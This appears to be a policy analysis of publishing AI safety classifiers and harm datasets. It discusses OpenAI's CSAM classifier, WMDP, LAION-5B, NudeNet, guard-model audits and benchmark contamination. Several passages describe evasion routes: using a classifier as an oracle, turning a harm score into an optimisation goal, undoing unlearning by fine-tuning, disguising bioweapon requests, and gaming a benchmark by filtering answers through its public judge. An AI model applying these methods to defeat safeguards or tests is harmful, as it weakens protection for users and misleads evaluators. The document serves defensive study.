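OpenAI had used hash matching and Thorn's classifier to check uploads to its products. On 16 November 2026, it announced its own classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Approved organisations can use it free of charge through an interface, but they don't get the weights. To qualify, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC. Small organisations can use ROOST's free moderation software, Coop, for both instead of building their own tools.

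NCMEC helped train, evaluate and design the classifier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes it as the first widely available one with a separate signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive. The new one would flag 520, of which about 100 would be abusive, so the share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%. OpenAI also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the first two figures.

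Fewer false alarms would spare reviewers a lot of work and protect innocent users' privacy. But we can't tell from these estimates how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first two figures are closer to precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the third to recall (the share of actual cases detected), so they don't contradict each other.

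An offender can still probe the classifier by uploading images to a platform that uses it, but the platform can then report the offender. The arrangement also has drawbacks for honest users, who have to send images to OpenAI and depend on it to keep the service running, as Perspective's users depended on Google.

### The model card and its worst figure

OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier. ROOST calls the card the first for any classifier of child abuse images. It covers the training data, the definitions and the trade-off between precision and recall, and explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. It also reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

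The most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. On this test set, the classifier was therefore between two and a half and four times as likely to miss abuse of a Black child.

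The gap on real platforms could be larger or smaller. Rodriguez and colleagues note that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's database, may perform quite differently. Other suppliers don't publish comparable figures, so outsiders don't know whether their classifiers are better.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that publishing such figures improves protection. A platform that knows about the gap can lower its threshold, send more images to human reviewers, or add a second classifier trained on different data. OpenAI and NCMEC learn which kinds of training data to look for, and other suppliers face pressure to check their own models. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite evidence that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition.

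Not all of them are disinterested. François, who co-wrote both articles, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the release. But the case for telling customers about a miss rate of nearly 40% doesn't depend on who makes it, because a platform needs that figure to decide whether a lower threshold is worth the extra false alarms.

### Do published weaknesses help offenders?

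Offenders can read published model cards too, but François and colleagues argue that secrecy alone is a poor defence because attackers find weaknesses anyway. They say platforms should rely on several layers of protection.

The history of PhotoDNA partly supports advocates of publication. But they take their argument from computer security, and the comparison is imperfect. A software company can often fix a published flaw within days, but fixing a gap in a classifier may take months and require images that only a few organisations can provide. Offenders could exploit the gap in the meantime.

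More importantly, the published average detection rate for a group doesn't show an offender whether a given image will pass, or how to alter one that won't. If each image's chance of passing were independent, someone who uploaded five images from the group with the worst detection rate would have a 0.9% chance (0.387⁵) of having none flagged. Similar images may well pass or fail together, so the true chance could be much higher, but the offender has no safe way to find out.

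Offenders can more easily act on a statement that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video, since they can choose which format to use. But customers need that warning at least as much, because without it they might rely on the classifier for video instead of getting one of the video tools that Thorn, Google and YouTube provide.

The objection seems weak against publishing broad error rates but strong against publishing specific instructions or examples of images that evade detection. The model card is only a few weeks old, and there is no evidence yet of offenders using it. Rodriguez and colleagues think companies stay silent largely because they fear criticism and legal liability. If so, the risk from offenders explains only part of the secrecy.

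### What can a company disclose without releasing the model?

OpenAI's model card shows that a company can disclose a good deal about a classifier while keeping the weights private. Companies should probably withhold only the information that would let someone predict the classifier's verdict on a particular image.

| Information | Reasonable audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of training data, definitions and untested uses | Everyone | Customers need it to choose a tool |
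| Error rates by age, race, sex and type of image | Everyone | Reveals unequal protection but not individual verdicts |
| Design of a hash function | Everyone, if it holds up under expert review first | Outsiders can find faults, but offenders can test edits |
| Scores or verdicts on submitted images | Vetted organisations | An offender could use them as an oracle |
| Lists of fingerprints | Vetted organisations, with independent checks | A leak makes false matches easier |
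| Methods that reliably defeat a current tool | The tool's owner | The owner needs time to respond |
| Classifier weights | The developer and perhaps a trusted evaluator | Allows unlimited private testing |
| Test images | Organisations that may lawfully hold them | Possession is a crime for anyone else |

A developer can keep its classifier's weights private and still let someone else measure the classifier's error rates. François and colleagues propose that a body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation hold a secure collection of verified images and run developers' classifiers on it. The developers would get back results for each type of image and demographic group without seeing the collection, and could publish them in a model card. This would make different developers' figures comparable for the first time. The evaluator would have to limit how often each developer could submit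 a model, because a developer who tried many versions could end up choosing one that happened to do well on those images.

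## What harm can a published harm dataset do?

Attackers use a published classifier mainly to practise evasion. A harm dataset raises other worries, because it contains harmful material or points to it. A reader might follow instructions in the dataset, or use its labels to find dangerous material elsewhere. A developer might train a model on it, or learn a harm score from it and search for whatever scores highest. Publication can also accidentally spoil safety tests.

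The evidence for these five routes is uneven. Some of the best-documented harm was accidental, and the most frightening result has been shown only on a computer.

### Does the content teach anyone anything?

Readers learn very little from a dataset of bare requests, because it leaves out the answers. The exception is a request so specific that it gives away an idea, for example by naming a weak point that few people know about.

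Datasets that include answers are more worrying, but an answer helps a criminal only if it is correct and hard to find elsewhere. The labels rarely establish either. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 272 studies of attacks on language models and defences against them, and released 166,200 outputs that models produced in response to harmful requests. These outputs respond to only 100 different requests, and some are refusals or failed attempts. Automated judges labelled them for harmfulness without testing whether the instructions work. One judge's label for the same output could change when the researchers changed the description of the target behaviour.

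WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the best example of a dataset filtered before release. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure how much a language model knows about biological weapons (1,273 questions), chemical weapons (408) and cyberattacks (1,987). Researchers also use the questions to test unlearning, which means altering a model to remove particular knowledge.

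A multiple-choice question with an answer key gives away a fact, so the team had to decide which facts were safe to publish. Most questions cover knowledge that leads up to the really dangerous knowledge, is close to it or is one component of it. The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team took legal advice on US export controls.

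The team kept 122 sensitive biosecurity questions as a private test. It also left out some areas of biology entirely because it thought even listing them in public would be unwise. A topic heading can therefore be sensitive too, which is another reason not to assume that every bare request is harmless.

Li and colleagues tested a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on both the public and private questions before and after unlearning. Its accuracy on the public biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%; guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the private questions was similar to these figures both before and after, so researchers with only the public questions would have reached much the same conclusion about the unlearning method. But this was one experiment on one model, and with 122 private questions the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

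Nobody has measured whether the published questions help a would-be attacker, or whether the withheld ones would have. The decision about which to withhold relied on the experts' judgement. Li and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that equipment and materials may be the real obstacle to making a weapon. They reply that some kinds of knowledge help people get around those obstacles, and that the obstacles may shrink.

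### Do labels make dangerous material easier to find?

Labels that help moderators find harmful material to remove can also help other people find it. This hardly matters when the dataset already contains all the material, but it matters more for huge collections of links, where people can use harm scores to narrow billions of entries to a shortlist.

LAION-5B was such a collection, though a general one rather than a harm dataset. It contained more than five billion links to pictures on the public web, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, had also used a classifier to flag entries as unsafe.

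In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images. He started with the links that LAION's own classifier had marked, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). He then checked those links with PhotoDNA. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

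The harm labels made abuse images easier to find, at least for Thiel, who also had PhotoDNA to pick out the known ones. Someone with only the labels would have had a list made up overwhelmingly of legal pornography and false alarms. If the classifier had marked 1% of the 5.85 billion entries (the percentage is invented), the list would have had 58.5 million links. Even if it included all 3,226 suspected entries, they would be about one in 18,000, compared with one in 1.8 million for the whole dataset. That would still be far too many links to search by hand.

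According to the study, its count of abuse images was a significant undercount, partly because "unsafe" classifiers miss some images and partly because some of the linked pictures had gone offline. A narrower label than LAION's broad one would be much more dangerous. A public score for child abuse images in particular would come close to being a directory of them, which is a good reason never to attach one to public links.

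The second case, NudeNet, involved the pictures themselves. Developers use this dataset of more than 700,000 images to train nudity detectors. In 2025, investigators found nearly 680 images in it that they knew or suspected to be child abuse images or other harmful material involving minors, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The nearly 680 images amount to roughly one in 1,000, a far higher share than in LAION-5B, presumably because NudeNet was assembled for its sexual content.

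NudeNet had been available to download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. It looked more closely at 50 of these and found that 13 had used the images. Some researchers trying to build safety tools had therefore probably downloaded illegal images without knowing it.

The two investigations established that everyone who downloaded the dataset received abuse images of real victims, or links to them. This is serious for the victims whatever the downloaders intended. Neither investigation reported that anyone had used the dataset to look for such images.

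Publication is also hard to undo. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are difficult to clean or withdraw when no central body hosts the data. LAION took its datasets down in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. 404 Media reported that LAION had removed 2,236 links after comparing its data with lists from child protection organisations. Checking images against those lists before the first release would have been much easier. Old copies remain in circulation, and publishing a correction can draw attention to what the publisher removed. Thiel told 404 Media that he had at first hoped to clean such datasets but had come to think that websites should stop hosting them.

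Withholding labels gives limited protection where anyone can produce new ones. For their work on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from models, Li and colleagues collected text about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They had a general-purpose language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detailed help it gave an attacker, and kept only passages that scored at least 9. An attacker could build the same collection. Published labels probably matter most where labelling is expensive or needs rare expertise.

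### What does one more training set add?

People have used public examples of harmful requests and answers to train open-weight models to stop refusing. This is probably the best-established malicious use of harm datasets, and it might seem a strong argument against publishing more of them.

The relevant quantity, however, is the added effect:

added effect = expected harm if the dataset is published − expected harm if it isn't

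Suppose 200 people want to misuse a model in some way, and 190 of them would succeed with what is already online. A new dataset comes out, all 200 download it, and 192 succeed. The dataset enabled only two more people to succeed, even though all 192 may have used it. Counting downloads or known cases of misuse would greatly overstate its effect.

Publishing another ordinary harm dataset probably adds almost nothing to people's ability to remove refusals from a model. Open-weight models that have been altered to stop refusing are easy to download, so most people who want one don't need to train it themselves. Anyone who does want to train one already has plenty of examples. Hong and colleagues' public collection of jailbreaks alone contains 445,752 prompts from 48 sources. Training also doesn't need to cover every kind of harmful request to stop a model from refusing, so one collection can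 usually replace another.

The situation is different when a dataset supplies knowledge that the model lacks. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. This reduced the models' margin above random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities. For example, if guessing gives 25% and a model had scored 40%, its score would fall to about 35%.

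Li and colleagues applied unlearning to an open model, Mistral-7B, and then trained it further on their collection of hacking text. Its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. All of that text was already on GitHub, but the collection could save a lot of work for someone who has an unlearned model and doesn't know which passages to use.

These two experiments suggest that a dataset's added effect depends on whether AI developers remove dangerous text before training. Training on the dataset adds nothing to open models that already contain its information, but it can restore that information to models whose developers filtered it out. Detailed technical material could therefore become more dangerous to publish as models become safer. But both experiments measured answers to test questions, and neither showed that a model trained on such material could help someone carry out an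 attack.

The Stanford study concluded that abuse images in LAION-5B probably had some influence on image generators trained on it, particularly where the same pictures appeared repeatedly. The size of that influence is unclear, because a model can also produce such images by combining what it has learned about adult pornography with what it has learned about children. Any such influence would be an unintended harm of publishing the dataset.

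The argument that one more dataset makes little difference can be true for each publisher and still be easy to abuse. If 48 publishers release datasets on that basis, someone can combine them into a collection far more convenient than any one of them. The argument is also weakest for the first dataset in a new area, such as a language or type of weapon that no existing dataset covers. A publisher who relies on this argument should be able to name the existing material that an attacker would use instead.

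### Can someone turn a harm score into a goal?

People usually use a harm score to steer a system away from harm, but someone who has the score can also direct a system to search for whatever scores as most harmful.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They worked with software that designs new drugs by proposing molecules, predicting their properties and favouring the ones that look promising. In simplified form, the software looks for a molecule m with a high value of:

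J(m) = A(m) − λT(m)

Here A(m) is the molecule's predicted biological activity, T(m) is its predicted toxicity, and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily toxicity counts against it. The researchers changed the sign of the second term:

J(m) = A(m) + λT(m)

Suppose λ is 1. Molecule P has a predicted activity of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1, and molecule Q has 0.7 and 0.9. The original formula gives P a score of 0.7 and Q a score of −0.2, so the software ranks P higher. With the sign changed and the same toxicity model, P scores 0.9 and Q scores 1.6, so the software ranks Q higher and searches for more molecules like it.

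In less than six hours, the altered system produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known nerve agents, although the training data hadn't included them. Others were new, and the model predicted that some of these would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

The rediscovery of known nerve agents is the most convincing part of the result, because it shows that the score tracked real toxicity. The predictions about new molecules are much less certain. A search for the highest predicted toxicity will find molecules that are toxic, but also molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. Biggio and colleagues had the same problem when their attacks on classifiers drifted into regions where the scores meant little. We can't tell how many of the 40,000 molecules fall into each group, because they existed only on a computer.

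Making and using a chemical weapon takes much more than a correct prediction. In their work on chemical security, Li and colleagues list the other steps as getting the ingredients, making the substance, purifying and checking it, moving it undetected and releasing it effectively. They point out that large chemical suppliers are unlikely to sell to someone attempting this, and that delicate reactions are much harder to do outside a proper laboratory. A list of 40,000 candidates doesn't help with any of these steps. Someone who could manage them could also use a known nerve agent, so a new one may add little danger unless it falls outside controls written for the known ones.

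In principle, someone could train a language model to write whatever a safety classifier scores as most harmful. They wouldn't need the classifier's weights, only access to a service that returns its scores. But the score mostly measures whether text belongs to a forbidden category. Instructions that would never work can score as high as instructions that would, so the model would learn to write text that sounds dangerous, whether or not it works. The classifier would also be best at blocking this kind of text.

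The reversal is therefore most dangerous when the score estimates physical damage, as a toxicity model's does. Publishers of scientific data and models should probably worry about it more than publishers of chat filters. The experiment shows that changing the goal takes very little effort once the rest of the system exists, but not how much a malicious group without those researchers' skills could have achieved.

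### Can publication spoil the tests?

If the questions in a safety test are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or because the questions turn up in data collected from the web. The test then partly measures how well a model remembers the answers. This can cause harm even without an attack, because a platform may choose a guard model for its high score and then find that it misses most of the harmful messages real users send.

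*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Every model did worse on the new prompts. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of prompts each classified correctly.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | All harmless prompts |
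|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is large, but the public and new prompts differ in more than novelty. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that hardly ever flags anything will do much better on the public set than on the new one.

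This accounts for nearly all of the larger Llama Guard's apparent decline. Young's totals imply that it flagged about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear difference. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its decline is real.

The mix of prompts also makes the models with the smallest gaps look better than they are. Because 93% of the set is harmful, a guard that flags many prompts of every kind will do relatively well on it. Granite Guardian 3.2 and the smaller Llama Guard, which Young recommends considering where operators expect new kinds of attack, got only about 65% of harmless prompts right, while the other eight models got at least 88%.

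Even Qwen3Guard's decline doesn't prove that it had seen the public prompts in training. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, presenting harmful requests as ordinary business or research. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a company's database. Many guards would pass that message, and a reasonable person might too. Young acknowledges that the gap could come from differences in style and that the study can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts written in the same style as the public ones, with the same share of harmless examples.

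A guard can also do better on public tests legitimately, even if its developers never saw the test questions. Several developers train on the published training portion of WildGuardMix and then report results on its test portion. This helps their scores because the same people wrote both portions under the same definitions. Those scores may be a poor guide to how well the guard handles messages from other sources.

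**Public judges.** Many safety tests use a classifier to judge a chatbot's answers, and publishing this judge can spoil the test even if the questions stay secret. A developer can build the judge into the product and show only the answers it rates safe. If the judge misses 10% of harmful answers, the product will get a perfect score on the test, while one in ten of the harmful answers the chatbot writes will still reach the user.

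*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and explains that MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps the judge for its AILuminate safety benchmark private to avoid it. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), MLCommons also withholds the attack prompts in its newer jailbreak benchmark, partly for the same reason.

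McGregor and colleagues rated 26 benchmarks on longevity, meaning how well their owners protect them from losing their value over time. They estimated the risk from each possible problem as:

risk = severity × likelihood

One problem is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. The reviewers gave this a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. They estimated that AILuminate's limit on such runs reduces the likelihood to 0.3, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. The benchmark receives points for this reduction in risk.

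AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. None of the others scored above 28. Six scored zero, including RealToxicityPrompts, which tests how readily a model writes toxic text, and BBQ, a test of social bias.

These scores show that hardly anyone protects their tests, but not how long an unprotected test stays useful. They are expert estimates, and at least one of the experts had also worked on AILuminate. The scale awards points for confidentiality, so it can't be independent evidence that confidentiality works. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly AI models caught up with humans on seven benchmarks. Models took longest to catch up on the private puzzles, but the researchers consider seven benchmarks far too few to support a conclusion.

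Hiding tests also makes it harder for others to repeat the research, which is why academics published the data for most of the low-scoring benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues think people making decisions about real products should be wary of public benchmarks, but they don't think all benchmarks should become private.

### How strong is the evidence for each route?

In the table below, "shown" means an experiment or investigation demonstrated the route. "Partial" means the evidence covers only one step or has another plausible explanation, and "argued" means the mechanism makes sense but lacks direct evidence. A dash means the route hardly applies. The ratings don't measure how much one more dataset would add, which is probably very little for removing refusals.

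| Type of dataset | Content | Labels as index | Training material | Score as goal | Spoiled tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | — | — | Argued | Argued | Partial |
| Requests with harmful answers | Argued | — | Shown | Argued | Partial |
| Expert questions, such as WMDP | Argued | — | Argued | — | Argued |
| Technical texts about attacks | Argued | Argued | Shown, on test questions | — | — |
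| Links with harm scores, such as LAION-5B | Shown, by accident | Partial | Partial | — | — |
| Sexual images, such as NudeNet | Shown, by accident | Argued | Argued | — | — |
| Measurements of chemical toxicity | — | — | — | Shown, on a computer | — |

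## What do defenders gain from publication?

The usual case for publishing safety classifiers and harm datasets is that outsiders may find errors the developer missed, small platforms may get protection they couldn't build, researchers may build better classifiers, and users may find it easier to contest decisions about their posts. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. It also matters whether each benefit requires full publication or could also come from gated access, which is limited to people who have been vetted by the owner or who accept its conditions.

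### Dialect bias in hate-speech data

The classic case of outsiders finding an error is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The researchers studied two public collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that paid annotators had labelled for offensive, abusive or hateful language. They estimated from the wording whether each tweet was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. Annotators had labelled tweets in this dialect offensive or abusive more often than other tweets.

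Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly applied the label, if we take the annotators' labels as correct.

| Training data and label | False alarms, African American English | False alarms, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

A single accuracy figure would have hidden the problem. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. Annotators had labelled so many of the African American English tweets offensive that a classifier could flag nearly all of them and still score well.

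The labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators to rate, from 0 to 1, whether tweets could offend anyone. When the instructions mentioned the dialect or the author's likely race, the average rating of tweets in African American English fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Some annotators may have given lower ratings just to avoid seeming prejudiced. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

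Other researchers could check the finding quickly because the data was public. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in all five Twitter datasets they examined. Davidson and Weber had helped create one of the collections that Sap and colleagues criticised. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to disregard signs of the dialect, which substantially reduced false alarms on text written in it, with little loss in detecting hate speech.

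Researchers who can only query a finished classifier can find a bias but probably not its source. Sap and colleagues showed that Jigsaw's Perspective classifier gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% but gave "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers could measure Perspective's biases but not explain them, because Jigsaw didn't document who had labelled its training data or how.

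Bias against African American English has persisted since its discovery. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites a recent audit in which language models rated the same sentences as more toxic in African American English than in standard English.

### What have audits of guard models found?

Several teams audited open guards for similar biases in 2026, with mixed results. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge on sentences from the web. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 21.5% for cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of sentences that mentioned women, compared with 19.4% for men. The other two guards showed the same pattern.

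However, the sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences about Central Americans, but 99.3% of those sentences contained a word from a list of sexual terms. Many were probably pornographic, so the guard may have reacted to the sexual content rather than the nationality. Stranisci and colleagues also report that two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that guards flagged. But the students were deciding what to remove from training data, not what a chatbot should say, and the 500 sentences they judged were deliberately chosen to overrepresent cases where the automated systems disagreed.

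*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) avoids the first problem by inserting seven groups into the same 421 sentence templates. Two of the four language models it tested missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. It attributes differences in false alarms to the make-up of the test set, a reason for caution about the results from web sentences.

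Audits can also show that a guard is unsuitable for a particular job. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every post that community members considered friendly or proud. Its developers built it for chatbot requests, so this isn't a failure at its intended task, but the finding is relevant to a forum replacing Perspective.

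### LatchBio's test of biology requests

The most detailed recent audit came within days of Mistral's release of Shieldstral in August 2026. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six open guards on 33 dangerous tasks and 40 legitimate ones. LatchBio took the tasks from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that its staff had helped to build.

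The benchmark's dangerous tasks read like ordinary laboratory work, with the hazard hidden in attached data. In one, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence file shows that it is a toxin. The legitimate tasks come from published research but often contain alarming words. In one of these, a user asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which someone developing an antivenom might need.

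LatchBio included the data files in each guard's input, ran every task three times and took the majority verdict. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, which accept a written policy, received one about biological weapons. The other four guards used their built-in categories.

| Guard | Dangerous tasks flagged | Legitimate tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
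| Shieldstral, strictest threshold tried | 24% | More than 50% |
| Shieldstral, threshold with most correct verdicts | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | 9% | 12% |

WildGuard flagged 11 of the 40 legitimate tasks and Qwen3Guard flagged 14. Llama Guard 4, the most accurate of the six guards, classified about 58% of all 73 tasks correctly, while a guard that never flagged anything would classify about 55% correctly. LatchBio gives Nemotron's overall accuracy as roughly 28%, but the figures in the table imply about 52%.

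Changing Shieldstral's threshold didn't help, because it gave dangerous tasks a lower average score (0.005) than legitimate ones (0.072). When one dangerous task and one legitimate task were chosen at random, it scored the dangerous one higher only 41% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

The guards' stated reasons were often wrong too. Llama Guard 4 cited its weapons category 34 times on legitimate tasks and three times on dangerous ones. It flagged the dangerous ones as "Code Interpreter Abuse", perhaps because they contained scripts or sequence files. Qwen3Guard labelled a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes as "Sexual Content". The reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard was about the right subject, but the model found no violation in 84% of trials on dangerous tasks. WildGuard sometimes responded to long DNA sequences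 with repetitive nonsense.

The title of LatchBio's article claims more than the test shows. The test measured whether guards flagged requests, not whether an AI model would have answered them usefully or whether other safeguards would have stopped it from answering. The benchmark's designers also hid the hazards so that finding them would require analysing sequences, but the guards had no tools for this. Of the guards with fixed categories, only Llama Guard 4 has categories that explicitly mention biological weapons.

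The samples are small enough that part of the gap between Llama Guard 4's 76% and 55% could be due to chance. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that an ideal system would accept every legitimate task. They have made two example tasks public but restrict access to the full benchmark. The restriction is sensible for disguised pathogens, but it means most readers have to trust the team's judgement about which tasks were dangerous.

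The result is still useful to someone choosing a guard. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured a false alarm rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on a set of harmless prompts. A biology company that relied on that figure would get far more false alarms than it expected.

### Would these audits survive gated access?

LatchBio needed the guards' verdicts, scores and stated reasons, which a hosted service could supply without releasing the weights. Wintermute and colleagues had already tested 16 combinations of closed AI models and agent software through ordinary paid access. The combinations refused 7–74% of the legitimate tasks and 1–62% of the dangerous ones, and most refused legitimate tasks at least as often as dangerous ones. So outsiders can also find serious errors in closed systems.

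But they couldn't tell which part of a closed system was at fault. The provider's filter caused most of the refusals, but that filter might have been an input classifier, an output classifier or something else. LatchBio turned to open guards partly for this reason. Direct access to each closed classifier would also have solved the problem.

An auditor needs a lot of queries, though. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that comparing groups precisely takes many queries for each group. If the false alarm rate is about p in both groups and the auditor tests n harmless items from each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly:

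margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If p is 10%, a margin of two percentage points requires about 1,730 items per group, or 12,100 for seven groups. This audit would take four months on a service that allowed 100 queries a day.

The classifier also has to stay the same during the audit. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without keeping old versions available. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49% and changed the ranking of 37 language models. A provider could avoid this by keeping dated versions online, but researchers had no way to make Jigsaw do so.

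Another objection to gated access is that it lets the owner choose its critics. LatchBio didn't need Mistral's permission to publish an embarrassing result. An established university can usually get through an application process, but an independent researcher or a campaign group may not, and an owner could reject people it expects to be hostile. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's criteria for granting access to Perspective were opaque. This makes it hard to tell whether Jigsaw turned critics away.

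The audits would probably still be possible with gated access to labelled datasets if owners readily approved requests. But Davidson and colleagues would have needed up to five approvals to compare five datasets, and a refusal from the owner of the worst one could have hidden its faults.

### Do small platforms use open safety tools?

Open safety tools are heavily used, but the best figures are for software other than classifiers. Osprey, which ROOST distributes for free, applies a platform's own rules to events on its service. According to ROOST, Bluesky runs more than 45 million events a day through Osprey, and the first set of automated rules led to more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Discord processes far more events, and Matrix.org is adopting the tool.

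These figures show adoption, but not how many of the enforcement actions were correct. Bluesky and Discord also aren't small, and the evidence for smaller platforms is mostly individual examples. ROOST has a case study of Kyodo, a small team that uses ROOST's moderation software, Coop. Discord's *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety* adds that Musubi sells a managed service based on Coop, which might suit platforms without engineers to run Coop themselves.

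There seem to be no comparable public figures for guard models. OpenAI says it released gpt-oss-safeguard so that anyone could use the approach it had developed internally, and names SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and Discord as early testers. At Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), a hackathon on child safety, companies tried the model and OpenAI's moderation service for a few days, but this doesn't show that they rely on the model.

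ROOST makes a reasonable case that small platforms need help. In its account of the November 2026 release of OpenAI's image classifier, ROOST says a small group of companies makes the vast majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report little or nothing. It argues that many of these providers are willing to report but lack the tools, and that tighter regulation without better tools might leave only the incumbents able to comply. ROOST is an advocate, however, and some providers may not want to look for anything to report. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* notes that Meta, Reddit and Snap were absent from ROOST, which could limit its influence on common standards.

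According to ROOST, a platform needs more than a classifier. It also needs trained reviewers, records of their decisions and a way to report crimes. A volunteer forum that downloads a guard model gets none of these. Coop provides software for review, record-keeping and reporting, and publishing it creates little risk of evasion because each platform can keep its rules and thresholds private. The success of Osprey and Coop is therefore a good argument for publishing moderation software, but only a weak one for publishing classifier weights.

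Small platforms can also get a classifier's protection through a hosted service. Jigsaw offered Perspective for free without releasing the model, and the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. But platforms that use a hosted service depend on it staying open, and Jigsaw is offering no direct migration support when Perspective closes. One operator said in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread for users of the Discourse forum software, that they had no other toxicity tool.

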